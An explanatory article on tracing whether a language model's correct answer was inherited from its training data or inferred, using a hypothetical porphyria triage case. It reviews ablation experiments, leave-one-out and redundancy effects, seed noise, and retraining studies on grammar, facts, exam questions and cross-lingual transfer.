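# Tracing where an AI model's answer came from: removing training data and attributing answers to it

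## The question: was the answer inherited or worked out?

A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict how text continues by training on a very large body of text. Occasionally, a model gives a correct answer that the people who trained it for the task did not have. Tracing that answer means finding out whether the training data already contained it or the model put it together from other information. Most methods for doing this are recent, but the question goes back at least to the 1980s, when an information scientist began finding medical hypotheses that the published literature implied but nobody had stated in print.

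A hypothetical hospital wants help with triage, which means sorting arriving patients by urgency and likely complaint. It trains a language model on ten thousand patient notes, each labelled with a general nurse's probable diagnosis. A few of those patients had acute intermittent porphyria, a rare genetic disorder that causes severe abdominal pain, dark urine and weakness in the limbs. The nurses missed it every time and wrote "gastroenteritis" or "appendicitis". Then a new patient arrives with the same symptoms, and the model correctly answers "acute intermittent porphyria".

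### How the model learned

The hospital started with a model that a company had already put through *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of web pages, books and articles. Each item in the collection is a *document*, and the pieces are *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. The hospital then did the *fine-tuning*, which is further, much shorter training on a chosen set of examples. The diagnosis that a nurse attached to a note is its *label*, the answer that the training treats as correct whether or not it is.

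Pretraining and fine-tuning use the same mechanism. The *loss* measures how far the model's prediction was from the token or label in the data. The *gradient* measures how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would raise or lower the loss. Training shifts every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves on to the next batch of examples. This procedure doesn't record which document pushed which parameter towards which answer, so nobody can simply look up where "porphyria" came from.

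### Where the diagnosis could have come from

The nurses' labels did not supply the answer, porphyria, since the word appears in none of them. Averaging out the nurses' mistakes could not have produced it either, because averaging works only when people make different mistakes and some of them give the right answer, and the nurses always missed porphyria. Averaging has worked in other settings. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on records of chess games and found that it sometimes outplayed every player in its data. Players make different mistakes, so the move that the model rates most probable can be better than any one player's usual choice. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, measured the same effect with simulated experts writing about fictional entities. With 100 experts, each right about only a fifth of the facts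 and each wrong in its own way, the model answered more than 80% of the questions correctly.

So the answer came in by some other route, and there are five worth separating:

- The pretraining data contained a specialist's own text, say a chapter on porphyria with abdominal pain, dark urine and weak limbs among the signs to look for.
- It contained a paraphrase. A patient's blog post or a translated leaflet can carry the content of the chapter with hardly a word in common.
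- The facts lay scattered over several documents. A biochemistry paper names the disorder and the substance that builds up in it, a laboratory manual notes that this substance darkens urine, and a neurology article connects it with nerve damage in the gut and limbs. No one document joins the symptoms to the disorder.
- The model had learned a general procedure and applied it to a new case. From textbook examples about other diseases it might have picked up how to reason from a faulty enzyme to whatever accumulates behind it, and from there to what the patient feels.
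- A teacher model, meaning a model whose output serves as training material for another, had read the specialist and passed the diagnosis on.

An *inherited answer* is a correct answer that a training source supplied as a label, a statement, a paraphrase or text that plainly implies it. If the answer is a label, it can also be called an "inherited label". The diagnosis is inherited if the training sources include the chapter, the leaflet or a teacher's output that names the disorder. A *new inference* is a correct answer that no training source states or plainly implies, and that the model reached by combining or extending what the sources contain. The diagnosis would be a new inference if the sources held only the scattered facts and the general procedure, and the model worked it out from those.

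Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, built a test that a model could pass only by combining scattered facts. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and compass directions between well-known cities and five places with made-up names such as "City 50337". Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the place in question, and the researchers added noise to the figures so that the model could not match them against distances it had memorised. After training on about 5,000 statements per place, none of which identified the place on its own, the model could often identify City 50337 as Paris, or name its country and a typical food, at rates well above guessing. The study also found the ability unreliable, particularly in smaller models and for more complicated hidden structures.

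Models did worse in other experiments. Answering a "two-hop" question, such as when a person's closest friend was born, requires combining two facts. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models that had learned invented facts from separate fine-tuning documents failed completely at combining them without writing out their reasoning. They had some success when the two facts had appeared in the same document or together in the prompt. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the failure even in models that recalled the single facts with 97% accuracy. Adding combined facts to the pretraining data helped the models answer new questions only about people who appeared in those combinations.

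However, Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro, again answering immediately, correctly answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions about real-world facts. Perhaps real-world facts appear together all over the web, while invented ones appear only where the experimenter put them. That would reconcile the results, though none of these experiments establishes it. The scattered-facts explanation is therefore possible in the hospital case, but nobody should assume it.

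### A boundary of degree

The two definitions depend heavily on the words "plainly implies", and plain implication has no sharp boundary. The best-known illustration comes from Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, who in 1986 introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published work although no publication contains them.

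Swanson's first example concerned fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which cold cuts off the blood supply to the fingers. Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) describe it in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. One set of papers showed that an acid in fish oil (A) can reduce blood viscosity (B). Another set reported abnormally high blood viscosity (B) in patients with Raynaud's (C). Together, they suggest that the acid might help with Raynaud's. Neither set cited the other, and no other paper had cited both, so quite possibly no scientist had ever considered them together.

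The suggestion drawn from the two literatures mostly held up, but it was too general. Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College ran a controlled trial with 32 patients. Swanson cited it as support for the analysis in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989). According to the full report, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), the median time before an attack in the fish-oil group rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 after six weeks. The benefit appeared in primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, but not in the secondary form.

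Suppose a language model had read both literatures, and nothing else on the subject, and had proposed fish oil for Raynaud's. It seems right to count the proposal as a new, though shallow, inference rather than an inherited answer. The conclusion is obvious to anyone who sees the two viscosity findings together, but nobody had a reason to put them together. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, a text-mining study that revisited the example, ranked the terms with an indirect link to Raynaud's by how many intermediate terms they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, and it came 1,512th on a statistical measure of association. Such ranks depend on the ranking rule, and a physician could discard many of the higher-ranked terms at a glance, but they show how little would have pointed a reader of both literatures to fish oil.

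In an essay for the OECD, Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues mention the step from "dexamethasone helps patients with COVID-19" to "similar steroids may help too". This extension is very small, so it is likely to be true but not very interesting. In a letter about Swanson's work, Small and Garfield (1989) pointed out that the path from fish oil to Raynaud's might run through several intermediate findings rather than one, with A affecting B1, B1 affecting B2, and B2 affecting C. Each added link makes "inherited" a less accurate description of the conclusion, but any choice of the link at which it becomes false would be arbitrary.

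Written reasoning makes it even harder to separate inherited answers from those the model worked out. In one of their experiments, Abreu and colleagues asked models to combine two facts when no single simulated expert knew both. Accuracy rose from 34% to over 60% when the model could write down the intermediate fact first. They note that this makes the task easier, because the model only has to retrieve facts that some expert did know, one at a time. No source contained the final answer, but the model inherited every fact it used to reach it.

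The word "new" is another complication. Swanson and Smalheiser conceded that they could never tell whether someone had already thought of the fish-oil connection privately, so they limited their claim to what was in print. For a language model, "new" similarly means new relative to its training data. This can differ greatly from what people find surprising. Smalheiser and colleagues count a finding as undiscovered if it was published in full in an obscure journal that no living person has read. If a model repeated that finding from its training data, the answer would surprise the whole profession but would still be inherited.

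### Why a correct answer does not settle its origin

The porphyria diagnosis is correct under all five stories, so we can't tell from its correctness which story is true. A correct diagnosis may not even show that the model connected the symptoms with the disorder in any sensible way. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, discusses a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could reach the correct answer, the United States, through her birth year. It could also reach it because the actress and the country often appear in the same text, or because "United States" is often a good guess. To test whether models really combine separate facts, the researchers had to exclude questions where the name and the answer might have appeared together in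 training.

A correct answer can in fact count against new inference. By Bayes' rule,

odds of "no source has it" after seeing a correct answer = odds before × P(correct, if no source has it) ÷ P(correct, if some source has it).

Suppose the model gives the right diagnosis 95% of the time when a source contains it. Suppose also that it would need a three-hop inference without a source, and borrow Greenblatt's 34% as the success rate. For someone who began with even odds, a right diagnosis should then lower the probability that no source has it from 50% to about 26%. These numbers are only illustrative, but in general, the harder the inference would have been, the more a right answer points to a source, even though the natural reaction is to be impressed.

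A correct answer is evidence that a model worked it out only if we know the answer was missing from the training data. The experimenters had just invented the random name "City 50337", so no pretraining document could have linked it to Paris. The hospital can't rule out that the training data covered porphyria.

### What depends on it

A *weak labeller* is a person or model that supplies training labels but can't reliably give the correct answer. For porphyria, the nurses are weak labellers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this situation using models as both labeller and learner. They fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, and measured how much of the gap it closed between the weak labeller's accuracy and the accuracy GPT-4 reaches with correct labels. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about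 half of the gap, and nearly 80% with a modified loss that favours confident predictions. The researchers attributed this to weak labels drawing out capabilities the strong model already has, so the labels need not teach it anything. They also listed "pretraining leakage" as a limitation, because the pretraining data already contained human experts' knowledge.

Later work supports the idea that pretraining is what allows a model to surpass its weak labellers. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the exercise on hundreds of language model snapshots saved at successive points in pretraining. Early snapshots failed to surpass their labellers, but later ones succeeded, after a fairly abrupt transition. However, pretraining supplies ready answers as well as general skill, and this kind of result can't show which of them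 explains the improvement.

The difference affects how far the hospital can trust the model. If the model inherited the diagnosis, the fine-tuning has taught it to report what specialists once wrote. That is valuable, but the hospital would have no reason to trust the model over the nurses on a disease that nobody has described. If the model worked the diagnosis out, then training by weak labellers has produced knowledge that was in neither their labels nor the training text, and it might do so again. Anyone who hopes to train models on problems that no human can yet solve is relying on this second possibility, because no specialist has written down the answers to those problems.

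Researchers use several methods to investigate whether a model inherited an answer or worked it out. They remove documents that may have supplied the answer and train the model again, or they train models only on text from before a discovery, or on data that excludes every expert answer. When retraining costs too much, they try to erase chosen material from the trained model, or they use a formula to estimate each document's influence. They also search the training text for the answer. When somebody announces that a model has made a discovery, specialists look for a paper it might have come from.

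## What removing data can prove in principle

The most direct way to find out whether a specialist's text gave the model its porphyria diagnosis is to remove that text from the training data, retrain the model from scratch, and compare the new model's answer about the same patient with the old one's. This kind of test is called an *ablation*. On a large model it costs far more than most people can pay, but it is still the place to start because many of the cheaper methods are designed to predict what an ablation would show.

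### The effect of a set of documents

Let D be the full training data, S the documents to remove, and A the training procedure, so that A(D) is the model that comes out of training on D. Let f be whatever we want to measure about that model, here the probability that it names porphyria for this patient. Then

effect of S = E[f(A(D))] − E[f(A(D without S))].

The E means an average over *seeds*. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, chiefly the starting values of the parameters and the order of the examples. Two runs on identical data with different seeds produce different models, and one might recognise porphyria while the other doesn't. If the hospital trained one model with the specialist's chapter and one without, it couldn't tell whether a changed diagnosis came from the missing chapter or from the random choices in training.

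Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how much a retrained model's output depends on the random seed. They treated the output as its expected value plus noise, and compared the variance from the seed with the variance from training on different random subsets of the data. In a small image classifier, the seed contributed 3.43 times as much variance as the data. In two language models, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39. Averaging over R runs divides the noise variance by R, and estimating the noise requires at least two runs on the same data. Random subsets differ in many examples, so noise should matter much more when the only change is one missing chapter.

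A related definition takes less compute to measure. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) compares the average performance of models trained on random subsets of the data that include a given text with that of models trained on subsets that lack it. The same models can be reused for every text, so nobody has to retrain once per document. But the result describes a text's effect in a typical subset, and the hospital wants to know its effect in the data its model actually had.

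### One document or fifty copies

When S is a single document, the quantity above is the *leave-one-out effect*. It cannot show whether the chapter supplied the diagnosis when there is *redundancy*, meaning that many sources provide the same answer, because removing any single source then changes nothing.

Suppose the pretraining data contains k copies or paraphrases of the key passage. Each has an independent chance q of teaching the model the diagnosis, and the model has no other way to learn it. The chance of a right answer is then

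P(right) = 1 − (1 − q)^k.

With k = 50 and q = 0.1, this comes to 0.9948. Removing one copy lowers it to 0.9943. With half the copies removed, the model is still right 93% of the time, and with only five left, it is right 41% of the time. With all fifty removed, the chance is zero. Each copy has a leave-one-out effect of about 0.06 percentage points, which no practical number of seeds would detect, even though the model inherited the answer only from these copies. So a near-zero effect for a single document doesn't rule out that the answer was inherited.

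Adding up the fifty small effects gives about 3 percentage points, but the true effect of the group is more than 99. Starting from no copies leads to an overestimate instead, because the first copy added raises the chance by 10 points, and fifty times that is 500. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes this overestimate: two near-duplicates each look highly influential alone, though adding both has roughly the same effect as adding one. In *A Survey of Data Attribution* (2025), Deng, Hu and colleagues note that work on groups often assumes the effects add up. That assumption fails for redundant sources, and the only reliable way to measure their combined effect is to remove them all together.

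Real models behave in much the same way. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random halves of a set of 1,500 question-and-answer records. A thousand of the records were unique, and the other 500 were 100 records in five versions each, differing by a single token. The models reproduced the answers from records with near-duplicates far more closely than those from unique records, with average scores of 0.363 and 0.070 on a standard measure of text overlap. Yet the records with near-duplicates appeared to matter less when judged by loss, since including one lowered the model's loss on it by only 0.495 on average, compared with 1.41 for a unique record.

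Even a passage with no duplicates can leave very little trace. Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, trained 32 small GPT-2 models from scratch, with eight seeds in each of four conditions. Early in training, they replaced one row of a 256-row batch with text containing a short passage, and otherwise kept the paired runs identical. Fifty steps later, in all eight seeds, the models that had seen the passage predicted it better than those that hadn't. By the end of training, they could no longer detect a difference.

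They also report the smallest effect they could have detected, and a finding of no effect means little without that number. For a passage about an invented person, the early effect was 0.039 nats (a unit of prediction loss) and the final test could have detected an effect as small as 0.025, so the effect had probably shrunk. For a passage about a real person, the early effect was 0.044, but the final test could only have detected an effect of 0.079 or larger, so it would have missed the effect even if nothing had faded.

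### Influence on a whole distribution of models

Earlier work had found that *training-data attribution* methods, which score how much each training example contributed to a given output, predict the results of leave-one-out retraining badly. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) argue that leave-one-out measurement is noisy rather than invalid. They trained a small network on data about the strength of concrete and removed one example at a time. With few random seeds, the predicted and measured effects hardly correlated. With hundreds of seeds per dataset, the correlation between the average predicted and measured effects approached 90%.

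The researchers also question whether comparing averages is enough. If training is random, a dataset determines a distribution of possible models, and removing an example changes that distribution. Ways to measure the change include the shift in the mean, the change in variance, and the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability would have to move to turn the first distribution into the second. In a toy regression problem, they found one training point whose removal barely moved the average prediction but made predictions vary much more from run to run. A method that compared only averages would have ranked that point as unimportant.

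Which data look influential depends on whether influence is measured by the change in the mean or in the variance. The researchers ranked random subsets of the data twice, once by how much removing them changed the mean and once by how much it changed the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% in one setting and 11% in another, about what two random orderings would give. The experiments used small networks and small datasets, so the figures may not carry over to language models.

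The distinction still matters for the hospital. Suppose that after an ablation the retrained models are right about porphyria half the time on average. Every model might recognise half the patients, or half the models might recognise nearly every patient and the rest none, because only some of them learned the connection. The average effect is the same in both cases, so only the results of the separate runs can distinguish them.

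### What follows if the answer vanishes or survives

If the hospital removes the whole group and the diagnosis disappears, the removed text was necessary, given everything that stayed in. Necessity differs from sufficiency, and *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) formally defines both. The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both occurred. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the cause would have produced the outcome in a case where both were absent. Neither probability determines the other. In the example with fifty copies, a single copy has a probability of necessity of about 0.06% and a probability of sufficiency of 10%. For all fifty together, the figures are 100% and 99.5%.

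An ablation tests whether the chapter was necessary for the diagnosis. To test whether it was sufficient, the hospital would have to start with data that contains no source for the diagnosis and then add the chapter.

Showing that a text was necessary for an answer also doesn't show how the model used it. A chapter on porphyria states the diagnosis, but it also explains how a faulty enzyme lets a substance build up in the body. A model that had been repeating the diagnosis would fail without the chapter, but so might a model that had been using the explanation to work the diagnosis out. Deleting only the sentences that link the symptoms to the disorder, while keeping the biochemistry, gives a much clearer result.

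If the model still gives the diagnosis after the ablation, either it inferred the diagnosis or the hospital missed a source. The second possibility is serious. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact match from the training data and retrained from scratch. The new model could still complete up to 40% of the passages. The researchers checked a few of these at random and found near-duplicates of every one still in the training data. Removing all text that shared any five consecutive tokens with a passage cut the share to about 1%, and more of the remaining passages were predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

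Models can also infer what was removed from the data that remains, at least in grammar. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, studied phrases such as "a beautiful five days". They removed all 2,448 examples they could find from a 100-million-word corpus and trained new models. Accuracy at telling the correct phrase from four faulty versions fell from about 70% to 47%, where guessing would give 6.25%. To test whether overlooked examples could explain the 47%, they added 300 examples of a scrambled word order to the data, as though a filter had missed them, and their conclusions held. The models apparently generalised from related phrases such as "a few days is all we need", because they did even worse when the researchers removed those too.

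### How much to remove

Liu and colleagues' first filter removed too little, and the obvious remedy is to remove more. Yang (2025), in *Unlearning as Ablation*, proposes removing a result's "forget-closure": all its direct statements and paraphrases, the intermediate results that entail it, and the multi-step chains from which a model could reconstruct it. The model must then derive the result again using only a permitted set of basic principles and tools. Yang has not run the experiment, but the reason for removing so much is sound. A model could learn the answer from a leaflet that lists abdominal pain, dark urine and weak limbs under a heading that names porphyria only by an old synonym, and a search for "porphyria" would miss that leaflet.

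But a new inference has to start from known facts. In the hospital's case, those facts are scattered across the biochemistry paper, the laboratory manual and the neurology article. A forget-closure that includes every chain of reasoning would cover those facts too. A model that still succeeded after they were removed would be very impressive, but failure would prove little, since a specialist who had never read them would also fail.

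Under the definitions used here, the hospital should remove text that states or plainly implies the diagnosis and keep the separate facts. The line between them is blurred, so it makes sense to try more than one removal. The hospital could first remove only explicit statements, then also paraphrases and text that plainly implies the diagnosis, and finally the separate facts too. An inherited answer should be gone by the second removal. An inferred one should survive the second but not the third, which is roughly the pattern Misra and Mahowald found.

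### The smallest adequate experiment

Five things are needed before an ablation can tell the hospital much:

- models trained on the full data;
- models trained after the targeted removal;
- models trained after a *matched random removal*, in which the same amount of similar but unrelated data is missing;
- several seeds for each of these;
- a test of the prerequisite skills, meaning whatever the model would need in order to infer the answer.

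The matched removal is needed because a model trained on less medical text may get worse at medicine generally. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) used this control in experiments on grammar. The researchers removed sentences that bore on a grammatical pattern without containing it, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from removing a random group of the same size. They trained five models per pattern, and the targeted removal lowered accuracy more in all 75 pairs. Training length also has to be controlled, so Misra and Mahowald repeated some of the remaining text to keep the number of tokens the same for every model.

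In a hypothetical version of the hospital's experiment, with invented numbers, the company behind the model agrees to repeat the pretraining five times for each version of the data, and the hospital fine-tunes every model on the same nurses' notes. The hospital tests the models on new patients with confirmed porphyria, mixed with others who have ordinary stomach complaints, so that a model can't do well by answering "porphyria" for everyone. To test the prerequisite skills, it asks the models what accumulates when a given enzyme fails and has them diagnose other enzyme disorders. The matched removal takes out the same amount of text about unrelated rare diseases.

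| Training data | Porphyria patients diagnosed | Prerequisite questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Full data | 90% | 88% |
| Matched random removal | 89% | 88% |
| Targeted removal, outcome A | 4% | 87% |
| Targeted removal, outcome B | 4% | 55% |
| Targeted removal, outcome C | 47% | 87% |

If single runs typically differ from their average by about 4 points, the difference between two five-run averages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The 1-point gap between the full data and the matched removal is therefore within the noise, while the drops in the last three rows are too large to be noise.

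In outcome A, the model loses the diagnosis but keeps the skills, so it most likely inherited the diagnosis. It might still have inferred it using a removed fact that the prerequisite questions didn't cover. Outcome B has the same 4% but doesn't show whether the diagnosis was inherited or inferred, because the removal took out so much biochemistry that the model could no longer have reasoned its way to porphyria, even if it had before.

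Outcome C would excite people, but it calls for the most suspicion. Six overlooked copies would be enough to produce 47% without any inference, according to the formula for redundant copies with q = 0.1. The hospital should search the remaining text again. It can also run another ablation that removes everything connecting the disorder with the substance that builds up in it. The model should now fail if it was inferring the answer from that link, but still score about 47% if it was drawing on six overlooked copies. The score could also fall in the second case if this ablation removed documents containing those copies.

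## Retraining with the relevant documents removed

Several research teams have run parts of the hospital's experiment on real models. They deleted or rewrote the text relevant to particular answers, retrained, and counted how many of those answers the new model still got right. The number usually fell but stayed well above zero, so much of the difficulty is working out where the remaining correct answers came from.

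### Grammar

Grammar suits this method because a program can search for a construction by its visible form, and models can learn grammar from a fairly small corpus. Misra and Mahowald's models still scored 47% on phrases like "a beautiful five days" after training without them. To check whether the models had learned something about English or would accept any odd word order, the researchers replaced each phrase in some runs with a scrambled version such as "ninety whopping a pages". Models trained on the scrambled phrases scored only 37% on that pattern, even though they had seen it in training.

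Something else in the corpus must have supported the correct pattern, so the researchers removed the likely candidates one at a time. Models trained without phrases that treat a plural measure as a single thing ("six months is a long time") gave the unseen construction a 36.5% lower likelihood on average. Removing phrases like "the usual forty dollars fine", which look at least as similar to the construction, had almost no effect.

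In *Filtered Corpus Training*, Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) also found that models can generalise from *indirect evidence*, meaning text that bears on a pattern without containing it. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* studies the same kind of generalisation with influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing training data without retraining.

But a diagnosis is a harder case than a construction. Misra and Mahowald's corpus contained more than 60,000 of the measure phrases, while the hospital's model would have to rely on a few scattered documents.

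### Facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment with facts in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They matched each trivia question to the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. They grouped the questions by number of matching documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on) and sampled 100 from each group. Then they deleted every document that matched a sampled question, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on the rest.

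Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many matching documents in the original training data. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the original model rarely answered those correctly either. The retrained model also trained for 30% fewer steps. It's unclear how much of the fall came from the shorter training, because there was no comparison model retrained with the same amount of randomly chosen data removed.

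Retraining from scratch for every new question would be far too expensive. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, repeat only a short stretch of the original training. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training data in order, along with *checkpoints*, which are copies of the model saved partway through training. For a fact such as "the capital city of Greece is Athens", they proceed as follows:

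1. They choose facts that the model learned at a particular checkpoint. It must have got the fact wrong at every earlier checkpoint, right at this one, and right at every later one up to a fixed point.
2. They search the batch of text just before that checkpoint for documents that mention both Greece and Athens.
3. They replace each of these with an unrelated document from the next batch, nearly always one with exactly the same number of tokens.
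4. They return to the previous checkpoint and train on the altered batch, keeping everything else the same.
5. They compare the result with a model retrained over the same stretch on the original text.

The last step requires a retrained model because repeating the same training on the same data gave different results. The researchers attribute these differences to splitting the work across many processors, and they ran each condition three or five times to average them out. Speck and Shepard avoided the problem in their much smaller models by making the training deterministic.

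Nadkarni and colleagues tested models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, each at two points in training. Replacing the documents that mentioned both names changed between 0.5% and 4.7% of the batch. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but it stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that type of question. Accuracy on other facts barely changed, so the replacement had not damaged the models generally.

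They then replaced every document that mentioned either name, between 17% and 44% of the batch, and the models no longer learned the facts. Documents that mentioned only one of the names had apparently helped too. The failure may have another cause, though. The test ranks candidate answers by their probability, and a model trained for a long stretch without the word "Athens" may give it a lower probability whatever the question. The researchers warn that large removals change word frequencies.

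They suggest several explanations for the correct answers that remained after the narrower replacement, including earlier batches of text and chains of documents that link the two names. These explanations imply different origins for an answer. A model trained on "Athens is the capital of Greece" in an earlier batch learned the answer directly from that text, while one trained on a chain of documents may have inferred it. Retraining a single stretch can't show which happened, because the model keeps whatever it learned before that stretch.

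The same procedure works when the suspected cause is a detail in the text. Nadkarni and colleagues tested gender bias with sentences about two people, such as a developer and a designer, and a pronoun that refers to one of them. They measured how much more accurately the models resolved the pronoun when it fitted the stereotype for the profession than when it didn't. Then they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mentioned those professions. This changed 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but less than 1% of the tokens, and the accuracy gap narrowed in both models for both male and female stereotypes. The tests used only 18 to 91 sentence pairs each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

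### Exam questions

Exam questions can seldom be reduced to a pair of names, so Nadkarni and colleagues matched documents to them with two standard search methods: BM25, which scores shared keywords, and DPR, which compares numerical representations of meaning. They replaced the 1,000 highest-scoring documents for each question. The table gives the percentage of questions that the retrained models answered correctly on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and on two sets of science questions, OpenBookQA and SciQ.

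| Questions | Model size | Original text | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1B | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| MMLU | 7B | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 1B | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 7B | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| SciQ | 1B | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| SciQ | 7B | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

The researchers chose only questions that the original model had answered correctly. Retraining on unchanged text still produced wrong answers to between 10% and 22% of them. Anyone who compared the altered runs with the original model would have mistaken those errors for an effect of the missing documents.

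Replacing the matches lowered accuracy in every row but never brought it down to the baseline. A longer list of matches would probably not have lowered it much further, because doubling the list to 2,000 documents per question changed very little in exploratory runs. The researchers conclude that existing methods of finding relevant documents don't fully explain what the models can do.

They also ran the experiment in reverse, moving relevant documents forward from the next batch to see whether the model would learn the answers sooner. With BM25 matches, the larger model's accuracy on SciQ questions it had not yet learned rose from 11.9% to 59.4%. The smaller model's accuracy on OpenBookQA rose only from 15.2% to 22.7%, still below the baseline.

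Inventing a document's contents is a cleaner way to test whether the document is sufficient. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) generated news articles, blog posts, encyclopedia entries and other documents about fictional events, and fine-tuned models on a mixture of these and ordinary web text. They tested the models only on questions that a strong model couldn't answer without the documents. Training raised accuracy, and the varied documents raised it more than bare lists of the same facts did. If that holds for medicine, a patient's blog post and a leaflet might teach a model about porphyria better than a table in a textbook. However, some results suggested that the models were learning the general character of the invented texts rather than particular facts, so a control for this experiment should include invented documents about something else.

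### Facts from another language

A search for English text about porphyria would miss a German textbook. This matters more the better a model can use in one language what it learned in another. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, measured this ability for English and Persian, which have different scripts and little shared vocabulary.

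The researchers started with a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, mixed with some English so that it would not forget what it knew. They tested it on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died (Princeton). For each fact, the model chose among five answers. The wrong answers were meant to be plausible, so a question about a capital city might include the country's largest other city.

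The researchers removed the facts from the Persian text at three levels. The mildest version deleted only sentences that named both the subject and the answer, such as Einstein and Princeton. A stricter version deleted every sentence that named the subject. The last replaced those sentences with neutral ones that kept the name "Einstein" in Persian but gave no information about him. A control deleted random sentences that named neither a subject nor an answer. All figures are percentages.

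| Persian training text | Text removed | Correct in Persian | Correct in Persian, if correct in English | Correct in Persian, if wrong in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0 | 27.5 | 24.1 |
| Full | 0 | 46.6 | 59.7 | 32.1 |
| Random sentences deleted | 7.79 | 47.2 | 61.6 | 30.1 |
| Sentences with subject and answer deleted | 0.61 | 40.0 | 48.9 | 30.1 |
| All sentences with subject deleted | 8.50 | 32.4 | 39.9 | 24.4 |
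| Sentences with subject replaced | 8.09 | 28.0 | 35.6 | 19.7 |

Random deletion did not reduce scores, so the lower scores in the last three rows come from the missing facts rather than the smaller corpus. The mildest removal clearly left a lot of relevant information in the corpus. After it, the model answered 30.1% of questions correctly in Persian when it got the same facts wrong in English, compared with 24.1% for the model trained without Persian. English text can hardly have supplied those answers. Oji and colleagues think the model learned them from documents that name the subject in one sentence and the answer in another.

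Deleting every sentence with the subject's name brought that figure down to 24.4%, about what the English-only model scored. Overall accuracy was then 32.4%, which is 6.4 points above the English-only model. This difference is only suggestive, because the researchers trained one model per condition and, with 500 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 2 points. The evidence is stronger for facts the models knew in English, where the score was 39.9% against 27.5%. Some knowledge seems to cross from English to Persian, but most of it doesn't.

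Information carried over from the English text mainly when that text mentioned the subject very often. On subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, the model scored barely higher than the English-only model. On those with 1 million to 10 million, it scored 51%, while the model trained on the full Persian text scored 82%. The effect of the neutral sentences is less clear, since they lowered accuracy when the test used statements but raised it by 2.9 points over plain deletion when the test used questions and answers.

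The choice of wrong answers also affected the scores. With plausible wrong answers, and counting only facts known in English, the model that had seen no sentence with the subject's name got 41.5% right for internationally known subjects and 25.0% for Persian ones. With random wrong answers, it got 48.7% right for internationally known subjects and 55.2% for Persian ones. A Persian name suggests a Persian city, which is often enough to pick the right answer from a list of random cities. The hospital should therefore check whether its model can distinguish porphyria from other rare causes of abdominal pain, because the model could rule out an unrelated condition, such as a broken wrist, without knowing much about porphyria.

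An answer that the model learned from English text and gives in Persian still comes from its training data. Someone who searched only the Persian text would find no source for it and might well conclude that the model had worked it out.

### Removing a whole field

Some researchers have removed an entire subject from the training data instead of looking for the sources of each answer. The study closest to the hospital's case is Rathi and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026). They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on web text from which a classifier had removed medicine but not biology. The largest models then scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects.

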